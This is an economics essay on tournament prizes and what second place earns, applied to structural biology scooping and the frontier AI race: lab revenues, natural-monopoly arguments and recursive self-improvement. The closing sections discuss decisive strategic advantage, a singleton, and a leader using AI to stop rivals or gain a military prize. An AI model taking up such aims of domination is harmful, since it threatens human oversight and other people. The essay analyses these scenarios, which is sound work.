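There is less evidence on proportional sharing in business. Cason and colleagues (2010) cite Zheng and Vukina's study of an American poultry processor that switched in 1984 from paying suppliers by rank to paying them in proportion to their performance. Zheng and Vukina estimated that performance improved, but they studied only one company, and it chose to make the change.

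Offering some reward may also matter more than how the reward is structured. In a field experiment described in *Does Workplace Competition Increase Labor Supply?*, Miller, Petrie and Segal (2019) found that a tournament prize raised working time and effort by more than 80 per cent compared with no explicit financial incentive, but effort was similar when workers earned bonuses in other ways, such as by the piece. Long hours worked for a prize are therefore not enough to show that competition is the cause.

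Creative work is closer to research than sums or sales are. In *Incentivizing Creativity*, Bradler, Neckermann and Warnke (2016) ran a large laboratory experiment with tournaments and with gifts added to people's wages. Tournaments raised creative output substantially, with no sign that they reduced people's enjoyment of the task. This result doesn't show whether one large prize would produce more novel ideas than several small ones.

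### From students to firms that spend billions

The findings on entry are the easiest to apply to large firms, because they depend mostly on expected reward and little on temperament. If only first place pays, a weak firm facing an outstanding rival has good reason to stay out, as the students did. If it can win a share of the prize, it has a reason to enter. But the students knew their rivals' past scores and could decline to compete without losing anything. A firm often learns how strong its rivals are only after it has built the laboratory, when leaving saves much less money.

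The 2010 study's finding of near-equal totals also applies to firms, because engineers who don't join a race work on something else. If sharing the reward draws a fourth firm into the field, the firm moves work to that technology from some other project, so whether the extra entry is worthwhile depends on what that project would have produced.

Lim and colleagues' case for several winners is harder to apply to technology races, because it depends on contestants disliking risk. A listed company whose shareholders own many other shares is closer to indifferent to risk, and their formula then favours a single prize. A founder whose whole fortune is in one firm may dislike risk more, as the students did.

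The size of the overspending in these experiments is not a reliable guide to how much firms would overspend, because it changed when Sheremeta altered the students' allowance and the overspending was absent when Lim and colleagues used neutral wording. A company with a lot of cash is also in a different position from a student with 120 units. The students' money was a gift for use within the hour, while a company's investors can ask for theirs back or refuse to provide more. Firms also have staff to calculate what a prize is worth. But the students had 20 or 30 rounds in which to learn from their mistakes, while a firm may run a particular race only once, and its managers may want to win for reasons other than profit.

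In the experiments by Sheremeta, Cason and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues, participants knew the prizes before choosing their effort. A firm in a technology race has to guess what second place will pay, and if it guesses too low, it may compete as though only first place paid.

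## Estimating what second place has been worth, in past races and in AI

A firm estimating what second place will pay can start from what runners-up earned in earlier races. The second-place ratio is easy to calculate once the figures are available, but for the same two firms it can be one-third or two, depending on what the analyst counts.

### How to calculate the ratio

Estimating what second place is worth requires a definition of coming first, which could mean releasing a product before anyone else or having the best product on a given date. It also requires a measure of reward, which might be revenue, profit, market value or, in science, credit, and a fixed period over which to add it up. The runner-up's total is then divided by the winner's. The last step is to find out how long firms usually stay in first place.

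Suppose that two firms sell rival versions of a new product and that A launches a few months before B.

| Revenue | Year 1 | Year 2 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Firm B | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| B's revenue divided by A's | 0.33 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

If first place means launching first, A holds it throughout, and the second-place ratio is 0.33, 2 or 1 depending on the period. If it means earning more in a given year, the ratio is 0.33 in the first year and, because the firms swap places, 0.5 in the second. Ranking firms by revenue and then comparing their revenue can never give a ratio above one, so this method cannot identify a race in which the later entrant earned more.

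The length of a lead matters because a runner-up that expects to be ahead next year loses little by being behind now. In the example, each year looks unequal on its own, but over two years neither firm gains anything from leading first. If A had kept its first-year lead for ten years, the same yearly ratio of 0.33 would have been a much stronger reason to hurry.

Estimates of what second place was worth often count only the firms that survived, which makes it look better than it was. Another common mistake is to treat everything the winner earned as a reward for winning. A stronger firm is more likely to win, but it would probably have earned more even if it had come second. The ideal evidence would come from races decided more or less by chance, where the losers could still be tracked afterwards.

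### What runners-up keep in structural biology

Structural biologists compete to be the first to work out and publish a protein's three-dimensional shape. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) used the field's records to measure how much credit a team gets when it loses such a race, or is "scooped".

Journals require researchers to upload each finished structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive keeps the structure hidden until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears within a year, the archive releases the structure anyway, so it also includes abandoned projects. Hill and Stein searched for cases in which a second team had already uploaded the same protein, or a closely related one, when the first team's structure became public. In these cases, both teams had finished the work without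 seeing the other's result. They counted the team whose structure came out first as the winner. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5 per cent of all projects in the archive.

In one race, teams at the University of California, Irvine, and Leiden University solved the structure of the same enzyme complex and uploaded their results a week apart in 2013. Irvine's structure became public two months before Leiden's. Irvine published in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years. Leiden published in a less prestigious journal and received 39, a second-place ratio of 0.75.

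This was close to the average. Scooped papers received 21 per cent fewer citations than winning ones (a ratio of 0.79), or 44 per cent of the pair's total. They were nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top ten journal, but only 2.6 per cent less likely to be published. Among papers in the same journal, the difference in citations was 4 per cent, so most of the penalty came from editors and reviewers who preferred new results.

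Hill and Stein could not assign winners at random, but they found the outcomes hard to predict and adjusted for differences between the teams. The division of credit depended on the teams' reputations. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65 per cent of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 per cent, less than the runner-up. The second-place ratio was 0.54 in the first case and 1.17 in the second.

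The figure of 0.79 applies to races in which both teams had finished. Teams that were still working when a rival published took 1.4 years longer to upload their structures than teams scooped at the last moment. They used the time to add more structures and analysis of what the protein does, which recovered some of the credit. The figure also leaves out effects on careers. Scooped scientists received 20 per cent fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34 per cent fewer.

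Hill and Stein then asked 822 structural biologists what they thought happened to the losers.

| | Scientists' estimate | Protein Data Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance that a scooped project is still published | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 59% | 21% |

The scientists' estimates imply a second-place ratio of 0.41, about half the real one. In Lazear and Rosen's model, effort depends on the gap between the prizes. If two papers split 100 citations, the real gap is about 12, but scientists who believe these estimates expect a gap of about 42, which gives them three and a half times as much incentive to hurry.

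Fear of being scooped seems to make scientists rush. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science*, teams in the most competitive races uploaded their findings two months sooner than teams working on less sought-after proteins, and Hill and Stein concluded in a companion paper that the rush lowered the quality of the work. To predict how racers will behave, a forecaster therefore needs to know what they think second place is worth as well as what it is actually worth.

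In commercial markets, the first company to enter has often lost in the long run. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that almost half of the pioneers had failed. Earlier studies had found that pioneers kept large market shares, but those studies used databases that left out failed firms. Early market leaders were much more successful in the long run than pioneers, and had entered an average of 13 years after them.

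### How long a lead in AI has lasted

The commercial race to build language models is much younger. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Korinek and Vipra (2024) recall in *Concentrating Intelligence* that in September 2023 they had described GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model on the market. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that outperformed the original GPT-4.

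Korinek and Vipra used a public leaderboard where people pick the better of two models' answers. A formula from chess converts the difference between two models' scores into the chance that one beats the other. The final column shows that chance, calculated from the scores they report for November 2024.

| Model | Score | Chance that the leader's answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT-4o | 1340 | – |
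| Google DeepMind, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1303 | 55% |
| xAI, Grok-2 | 1290 | 57% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1286 | 58% |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 | 1267 | 60% |
| OpenAI, original GPT-4 of March 2023 | 1186 | 71% |

The lead was small. Anthropic briefly held first place in March 2024, and Google took it from OpenAI in early August. OpenAI repeatedly released an update soon after a rival overtook it. xAI reached third place within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter.

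More recently, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises mostly rich countries on economic policy, plotted language models by quality and price in *Artificial Intelligence markets* and drew a frontier through the cheapest model at each level of quality. Over the three years to April 2026, the number of developers with a model on the frontier rose from two to eight. Large technology companies and specialised laboratories alike typically stayed on it for only a few months.

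The OECD's figures show that customers who would accept slightly lower quality had more sellers to choose from. They do not show that eight firms were competing to have the best model, because a cheap model of moderate quality can also be on this frontier. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. Customers' bills may not have fallen as much, because developers charge by the token, a fragment of text, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

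Some of the pressure on prices comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, estimate that these models match what the best closed models could do six months earlier. In November 2024, people preferred the answers of one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1, to the leading model's about 40 per cent of the time. Meta could give Llama away because the company earns its money from advertising on its social networks.

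If the six-month estimate is right, a developer can charge a high price for any particular ability only for a limited time. The estimate is a weaker guide to the developer's total revenue, because customers may stay with a supplier they know, or pay a lot for the small difference between the best model and a free one. Korinek and Vipra observed in 2024 that OpenAI still had far more users and sales than its rivals, although the rivals' models were nearly as good. The famous laboratories in Hill and Stein's study had a similar advantage when they came second.

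### What OpenAI and Anthropic have earned

For several years, the public knew the laboratories' revenue mainly from leaks, until Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Annual accounts in an American prospectus have to be audited, but half-year and quarterly figures usually do not.

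OpenAI has not published accounts of this kind. The writer Ed Zitron made its audited statement for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, lists the statement's revenue of $13.07 billion and operating loss of $20.92 billion, which it treats as reported rather than filed. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* gives revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $10 billion, based on investor documents that *The Wall Street Journal* saw.

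A Russian news report, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), gives Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter as $16.96 billion, up about 47 per cent from the previous quarter, while OpenAI's rose by about 50 per cent. The second-quarter figures below are calculated from those growth rates.

| Revenue, $ billion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Second-place ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13.07 | 4.59 | 0.35 |
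| Second quarter of 2026 | about 6.7 | about 11.5 | 0.58 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 10.0 | 16.96 | 0.59 |

The table ranks only the two laboratories whose revenue comes mainly from models. Google also sells frontier models, but its parent company, Alphabet, earns most of its revenue from other things, so comparing total revenue would be meaningless.

Most press reports instead quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts Anthropic's run rate at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by early March 2026, according to a report in *The Information* that Goldstein and Salib cite. Anthropic therefore overtook OpenAI in the spring of 2026.

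OpenAI's later run rate is in dispute. Dir.bg's *OpenAI губи над 10 млрд. долара за тримесечие въпреки рекордните приходи*, a Bulgarian report, says the company gave a figure of about $50 billion in October, some $20 billion below what investors had heard a month earlier. The quarterly revenue supports the lower figure. A company that takes in $10 billion in a quarter and grows by half every three months would take in about $3.8 billion in the last month, a run rate of $46 billion, and would pass $50 billion a month later. A run rate of $70 billion would require $5.8 billion a month, more than half of OpenAI's revenue for the entire quarter.

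The companies also count sales differently. When a customer buys through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic records the whole payment as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share of some such sales. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. If the cloud companies kept a fifth of those payments, subtracting their share would reduce Anthropic's third-quarter revenue to about $15.3 billion and raise the second-place ratio from 0.59 to 0.66. OpenAI would be ahead only if the cloud companies kept more than four-fifths.

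The ratio depends heavily on both which company counts as first and which period is measured. If OpenAI counts as first because it launched first, the ratio was 0.35 in 2025 and 1.7 in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI probably earned about $6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, judging by its run rate in March. It would then have earned about $36 billion from January 2025 to September 2026, and Anthropic about $38 billion. Although each company was well behind for part of that time, the smaller total would be about 95% of the larger.

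### Revenue, profit and the suppliers

Two firms can share a market without either making money from it. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but Nolan explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that investors could convert into shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss to the company. A second-place ratio based on net profit would therefore make a firm look worse as its value rose.

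Operating results, which leave out such charges, are more useful. Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, despite a small profit in the second quarter, and a loss of $567 million in the third. The third-quarter figure is probably not comparable with OpenAI's loss of $10.9 billion for the same quarter, though news reports compared them. OpenAI's loss is exactly 109 per cent of its revenue, the same as the adjusted operating margin it gave investors, which suggests that the loss is also adjusted to leave out some costs. Anthropic's adjusted margin, which leaves out pay in shares and non-cash gifts to charity, was 15 per cent, or a profit of about $2.5 billion. Unless OpenAI makes very different adjustments, the gap between the companies was wider than the headlines suggested.

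An operating result is still not the prize in a contest model, where effort is a separate term. A laboratory's effort is what it spends on research and on training new AI models, and its prize is what it earns from customers minus the cost of serving them. Subtracting research spending from the prize as well would count effort twice. OpenAI's losses therefore show that the company has spent far more on the race than it has earned from it so far, perhaps in the hope of larger prizes later, but not that its place was worthless.

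In 2024 there was reason to think the prize itself was tiny. Korinek and Vipra cited observers who believed that the leading laboratories' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. That resembled Gilbert's example of identical firms cutting prices against each other. It no longer describes Anthropic, whose adjusted margin in the second quarter of 2026 was 19 per cent even after research spending, so its customers must have been paying considerably more than it cost to serve them.

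A large part of the money goes to suppliers. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic spent almost $9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, or 55 per cent of its revenue. In 2025 it had spent $7.3 billion, far more than it earned. OpenAI depended on suppliers even more. Close to half of its $34 billion in costs for 2025 went to Microsoft, which was more than OpenAI received from all its customers.

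The suppliers face less competition than the laboratories do. The OECD cites estimates that Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for AI chips in 2023, and that three companies had 74 per cent of the cloud market. A seller with nine-tenths of a market can charge well above its costs, and it gets paid whichever laboratory is ahead. Some of the suppliers' revenue, though, goes towards building chips and data centres, which are expensive.

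The laboratories have also promised much of their future revenue to suppliers. Anthropic's computing commitments are nearly $900 billion according to the Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), and roughly $800 billion according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Even the lower figure is almost twelve years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. In the other direction, Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and four other technology companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside the public offering. Suppliers have good reason to keep several laboratories in the race, because the laboratories compete with one another to buy from them.

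### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve it more cheaply than two. Suppose training a model costs 10 and each unit of service costs 1. One firm can supply 20 units for 30, while two firms would together spend 40 because each has to train its own model. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) that AI has this structure, since a model is expensive to train but cheap to run, and each extra query lowers the average cost.

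Korinek and Vipra also thought the market might tip towards one or a few firms, even though competition was fierce when they wrote. Their INET summary, *Neural Network Effects*, lists several causes besides the fixed cost of training. A popular model generates data that its developer can use to improve it. Users get used to one system and don't want to learn another. Early leaders have tied up scarce chips, data and researchers. The laboratory with the best AI might also use it to build the next one and move permanently ahead, though this has not decided the race so far.

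Goldstein and Salib answer that fixed costs matter only relative to the size of the market. In the example, if customers want 200 units instead of 20, one firm spends 210 and two firms spend 220 between them. The second firm adds less than 5 per cent to the total cost, which customers might gladly accept in return for lower prices or a product that suits them better. Goldstein and Salib compare the roughly $1 billion cost of training GPT-5 with OpenAI's expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion.

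They also argue that following closely behind the leader is cheap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion would cost $125 million two years later. Performance also improves slowly as spending grows. For instance, if errors are proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power makes only 12 per cent more errors.

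Goldstein and Salib's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported spending just over $5 million to train V3. The model easily outperformed GPT-4, which had cost more than $100 million. Critics pointed out that DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure does too, and that others can now copy the method. V3 shows how far costs can fall, but it appeared about 21 months after GPT-4, so it is weak support for a lag of only six months.

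The strongest evidence against tipping is that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue, partly because of its coding tool. If data from users protected the leader, OpenAI should have kept its lead. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, who make up 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion users a week. The change in ranking agrees with Goldstein and Salib's argument that progress now depends less on collecting human text and more on building environments in which models can practise hard tasks. But Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and ChatGPT first grew among consumers, so the two may have led different markets for a while.

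Other evidence for natural monopoly is stronger than Goldstein and Salib allow. The cost of one training run is a poor measure of the cost of competing. OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, about two and a half times its revenue. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses mainly to investment in research and growth. But if rivals can catch up within six months, a laboratory has to keep repeating that investment to stay ahead, which makes it a regular cost of competing. Easy imitation stops the leader from charging monopoly prices for long, but it also makes it harder for any firm to recover its spending. If enough firms gave up for that reason, the market could still end up with very few.

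Falling prices don't settle the dispute either. Goldstein and Salib themselves describe two ping-pong ball factories, each able to supply the whole world, that compete until they sell at cost and neither can pay for its building. Customers would see low prices and two sellers until one closed. Whether firms leave the market is a better test. So far, more developers have reached the frontier than have left it, though investors have funded much of this. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, and OpenAI still loses more than it earns.

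Both sides may be right about different parts of the industry. Goldstein and Salib confine their argument to models and leave out chips and cloud computing. The OECD found the most competition among model developers and the most concentration among their suppliers.

### How many places AI has paid

Investors have valued both leading laboratories. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at well above the offer price of $83 and closed at just over $97. The founders' stake of about 10 per cent was worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, which implies that the whole company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the close. The headline figure of $2 trillion matches the opening price, which lasted only briefly. OpenAI was completing a private funding round at $1.25 trillion, which gives a second-place ratio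 of 0.71.

Investors could arrive at that ratio by expecting the two companies to split the market, or by believing that one will eventually take everything and giving Anthropic a 58 per cent chance and OpenAI 42 per cent. It is impossible to tell from share prices which they believe.

Revenue is less ambiguous because customers have already paid it. In frontier AI, at least two places have brought in revenue, and the runner-up has recently earned more than half as much as the leader. More than two places may well have done so, but the OECD notes that data on market shares are hard to obtain, and several open-weight developers give their models away.

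At most one laboratory has made a profit from AI. Anthropic was profitable in the second and third quarters of 2026 if share-based pay is excluded from costs. With share-based pay included, Anthropic made a small operating profit in the second quarter and a loss in the third, while OpenAI lost more than $10 billion in each quarter.

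## Judging whether a later lead in AI could take everything

The laboratories have shared revenue while people have done most of the research. If AI systems take over much of that work, a small lead could grow, and the final stage of the race might pay only the leader even though earlier stages paid several laboratories.

### How a lead could become permanent

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough to let its owner dominate the world. According to a 2020 summary of his book *Superintelligence*, a developer whose machine became strongly superintelligent months before any other might have time to stop every potential rival. The developer could then establish a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world with a single power in charge.

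A later lead in AI could take everything only if AI speeds up AI research enough for the leader to pull away, and the leader is able and willing to use its lead against the others. A large lead is not enough by itself, because a much weaker rival can still sell to customers who want something cheaper. The rival earns nothing only if the leader takes every customer or stops it from operating.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a lead could be decisive even if takeoff is gradual. If AI made technology advance 10 times as fast, a lead of 3 years could be enough, and at 100 times as fast, 0.3 years could be. Either lead would cover as much progress as 30 years did before.

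### When a three-month lead widens

Suppose that two developers follow the same path and one is three months behind. Write *A* for a developer's capability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

*k* × *A*ᵖ,

where *k* is a constant. The follower is always where the leader was three months ago, so the ratio between their capabilities is the factor by which the leader has grown in the past three months. The ratio therefore widens if the leader's percentage growth rate is rising and narrows if it is falling. That percentage rate is *k* × *A*ᵖ⁻¹, which rises with *A* if *p* is above one and falls if *p* is below one.

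Capability in the table starts at 1, and its initial growth rate would double it every four months if sustained. Each entry is the leader's capability divided by the follower's.

| Months since the leader started | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.68 | 1.83 |
| 6 | 1.46 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| 9 | 1.37 | 1.68 | 4.75 |
| 11 | 1.33 | 1.68 | 43 |

The follower stays three months behind, but the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's shrinks over time at *p* = 0.5 and grows at *p* = 1.5. In the last column, the leader's capability would become infinite after eleven and a half months, so the formula must fail before then. The ratio grows much more slowly when *p* is only slightly above one. At *p* = 1.1, it is 1.71 after three months and 2.35 after two years. A forecaster who expects *p* to exceed one therefore also has to say by how much and for how long.

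The value of a given capability ratio depends on how decisive the market is. If customers divide their spending according to capability, a constant ratio of 1.68 gives a second-place ratio of 0.59 at a decisiveness of 1 and 0.07 at a decisiveness of 5. Second place can therefore earn very little even if the lead never widens.

### What determines *p*

The exponent *p* is the percentage by which progress speeds up when capability rises by 1 per cent and the developer's staff, chips and data stay the same. Raising capability from 2 to 4 takes twice as much progress as raising it from 1 to 2, but at *p* = 1 the developer also progresses twice as fast, so each doubling takes the same time.

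*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives the same condition for algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less computing power to train a model of a given capability. The condition adds up two effects. The first is that past discoveries may make new ones easier or harder to find. The second is that better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find still better algorithms. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, the first effect is well below one, so the second has to make up the difference for the condition to hold.

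Complete automation of research would therefore not guarantee a widening lead, because *p* can stay below one if the difficulty of finding good ideas rises quickly enough.

Bottlenecks can also bring *p* down after a fast start. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost 50, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from 100 to 55. Making it a hundred times cheaper cuts the total only to 50.5, and further improvement can't bring it below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting burst of progress a growth spurt. People can also be a bottleneck, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human review of code had become one at Anthropic.

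Revenue, however, can widen a lead. A more capable model brings in money to buy more chips, which help to produce the next model. If the leader earns more than the follower, the follower no longer makes the same progress a fixed time later, and the lead can grow in months as well as in capability.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated the loop's strength by multiplying three numbers: the return to research effort, the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from better algorithms. If the product exceeds one, progress keeps accelerating on its own.

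They set the first number at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling every year. They set the third at about 6.5, so the second must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, must make research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that range, as the company's engineers estimated in a survey, each point raised productivity by about 9 per cent. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the productivity gain per point has been rising.

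The 15 per cent threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9 per cent figure. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort were still only tripling, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and 9 per cent would be enough to meet it.

It is also unclear how much AI progress speeds up when researchers become more productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that the pace of progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic's estimate implied that they would have to work about forty times as fast.

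Anthropic has published a more direct measure of what its AI does, the R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index showed Claude leading 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The index does not measure how much sooner the work gets done.

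Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI enables the company to make two years of progress in one. The company said in August that it did not believe its models had reached that point, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* But METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models might plausibly have reached it.

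METR also spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main result: since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI.

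If capability is the exponential of the index, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, steady percentage growth in capability appears as a straight line on the index. A steeper line means a higher percentage growth rate, so a rival three months behind on the same path would now trail by 1.9 times as many points as before. A value of *p* above one would produce this pattern, but so would faster growth in other inputs or a single improvement in method. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found an earlier acceleration of 90 per cent in April 2024 and linked it to reasoning models and a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

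METR's estimate has several weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index favours tasks with easily checked answers and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the acceleration was only 1.4 times when METR included all developers' models. Anthropic might therefore have been pulling further ahead of other developers, but METR suggested that the difference could instead come from measurement, for example if Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

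Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and that it appeared shortly before the company went public.

Anthropic changed its position five days after METR's report. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing in which the company says it has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it has observed from current models. The filing is therefore a forecast that AI will double the pace of progress. That forecast does not cover whether a further doubling would follow, which *p* above one requires.

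### Why rivals might keep up

A follower that can copy the leader doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's work. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay for the legal publication Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that this makes "race" the wrong word for the competition between the United States and China. They say there is no finish line, and the others can learn what to do next from each advance the leader makes. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1.

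Rivals can also train a model on a better model's answers, which developers call distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese developers ran distillation campaigns involving more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Spies may steal what rivals can't distil, because AI companies protect their models less well than governments protect nuclear secrets.

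The leader can close some of these channels. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, and METR's evidence came partly from models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic also withheld evidence from METR's readers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained, in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing the causes of the acceleration might give others a roadmap. Kokotajlo expected a leader to hoard its innovations in this way, though his argument fails if leaks also become ten times as fast. The record of copying since 2022 covers developers that were selling their best models, so it is weaker evidence about a leader that keeps its best model to itself.

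Chips and electricity are harder to multiply than ideas. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to the level of a developer's computing power. With 10 units of computing power, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing. In that case, a leader in algorithms would have to wait for more chips, which would give its rivals time to catch up. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next year, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

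Arbel and Tokson expect hardware and power to be the final limits, and think competitors may have the advantage there. They conclude that rivals will soon catch up once their own systems start to improve themselves, unless self-improvement brings exponential returns. The growth condition is less favourable to followers, because a follower on the same path never draws level unless it copies the leader or has more resources. Exponential growth keeps the ratio between leader and follower constant, and slower growth only brings it towards one.

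Other developers seem to be on a similar path. The newsletter post *2027* quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a November essay that the leading American laboratories were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If capability doubled every four months, a twelve-month lead would mean eight times the capability.

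Finally, rivals can respond before they have lost. Kokotajlo was answering the view that weaker competitors would form coalitions to balance the leader's power. Arbel and Tokson warn that a country that expected a rival to disarm it might strike first, perhaps with nuclear weapons. They also doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear forces, many of which are not connected to networks.

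### Commercial and strategic prizes

The commercial prize in AI, customers' spending, has so far gone to more than one company. A military or political prize might go only to the winner. Arbel and Tokson argue that new weapons usually bring a temporary advantage, because other countries soon build them too. The advantage would last only if the leader used it to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or frighten it into permanent submission.

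Faster progress in AI research need not increase the commercial and military prizes equally. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. A developer could pull far ahead in narrow capabilities while its customers noticed little difference. If those capabilities included breaking into computer systems, the lead might matter more militarily than commercially.

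Suppose the commercial prizes are 60 and 40, and there is a 5 per cent chance that first place also brings a strategic prize worth 1,000. First place is then worth 110 on average and second place 40. The second-place ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.36, and the gap between the prizes rises from 20 to 70. A large enough prize can therefore dominate the incentives even if it is unlikely, and a forecaster looking only at revenue would miss it.

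The two prizes may also go to different winners. If a government took control of a decisive military technology, the developer might receive little more than its commercial prize. The government would have more reason to care whether a foreign firm came first than which domestic firm did. The two prizes can also require opposite behaviour, because a firm earns revenue by selling its best model but protects a strategic lead by keeping it secret.

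### Racing on a belief

Each developer has to guess the 5 per cent in that example. In Lazear and Rosen's model, incentives depend on the gap between the prizes, so a developer that believes in the strategic prize has three and a half times as much reason to try harder as one that doesn't, even if no such prize exists. The actual prizes determine only what the developers eventually gain or lose. Structural biologists similarly misjudged how much they would lose by being scooped.

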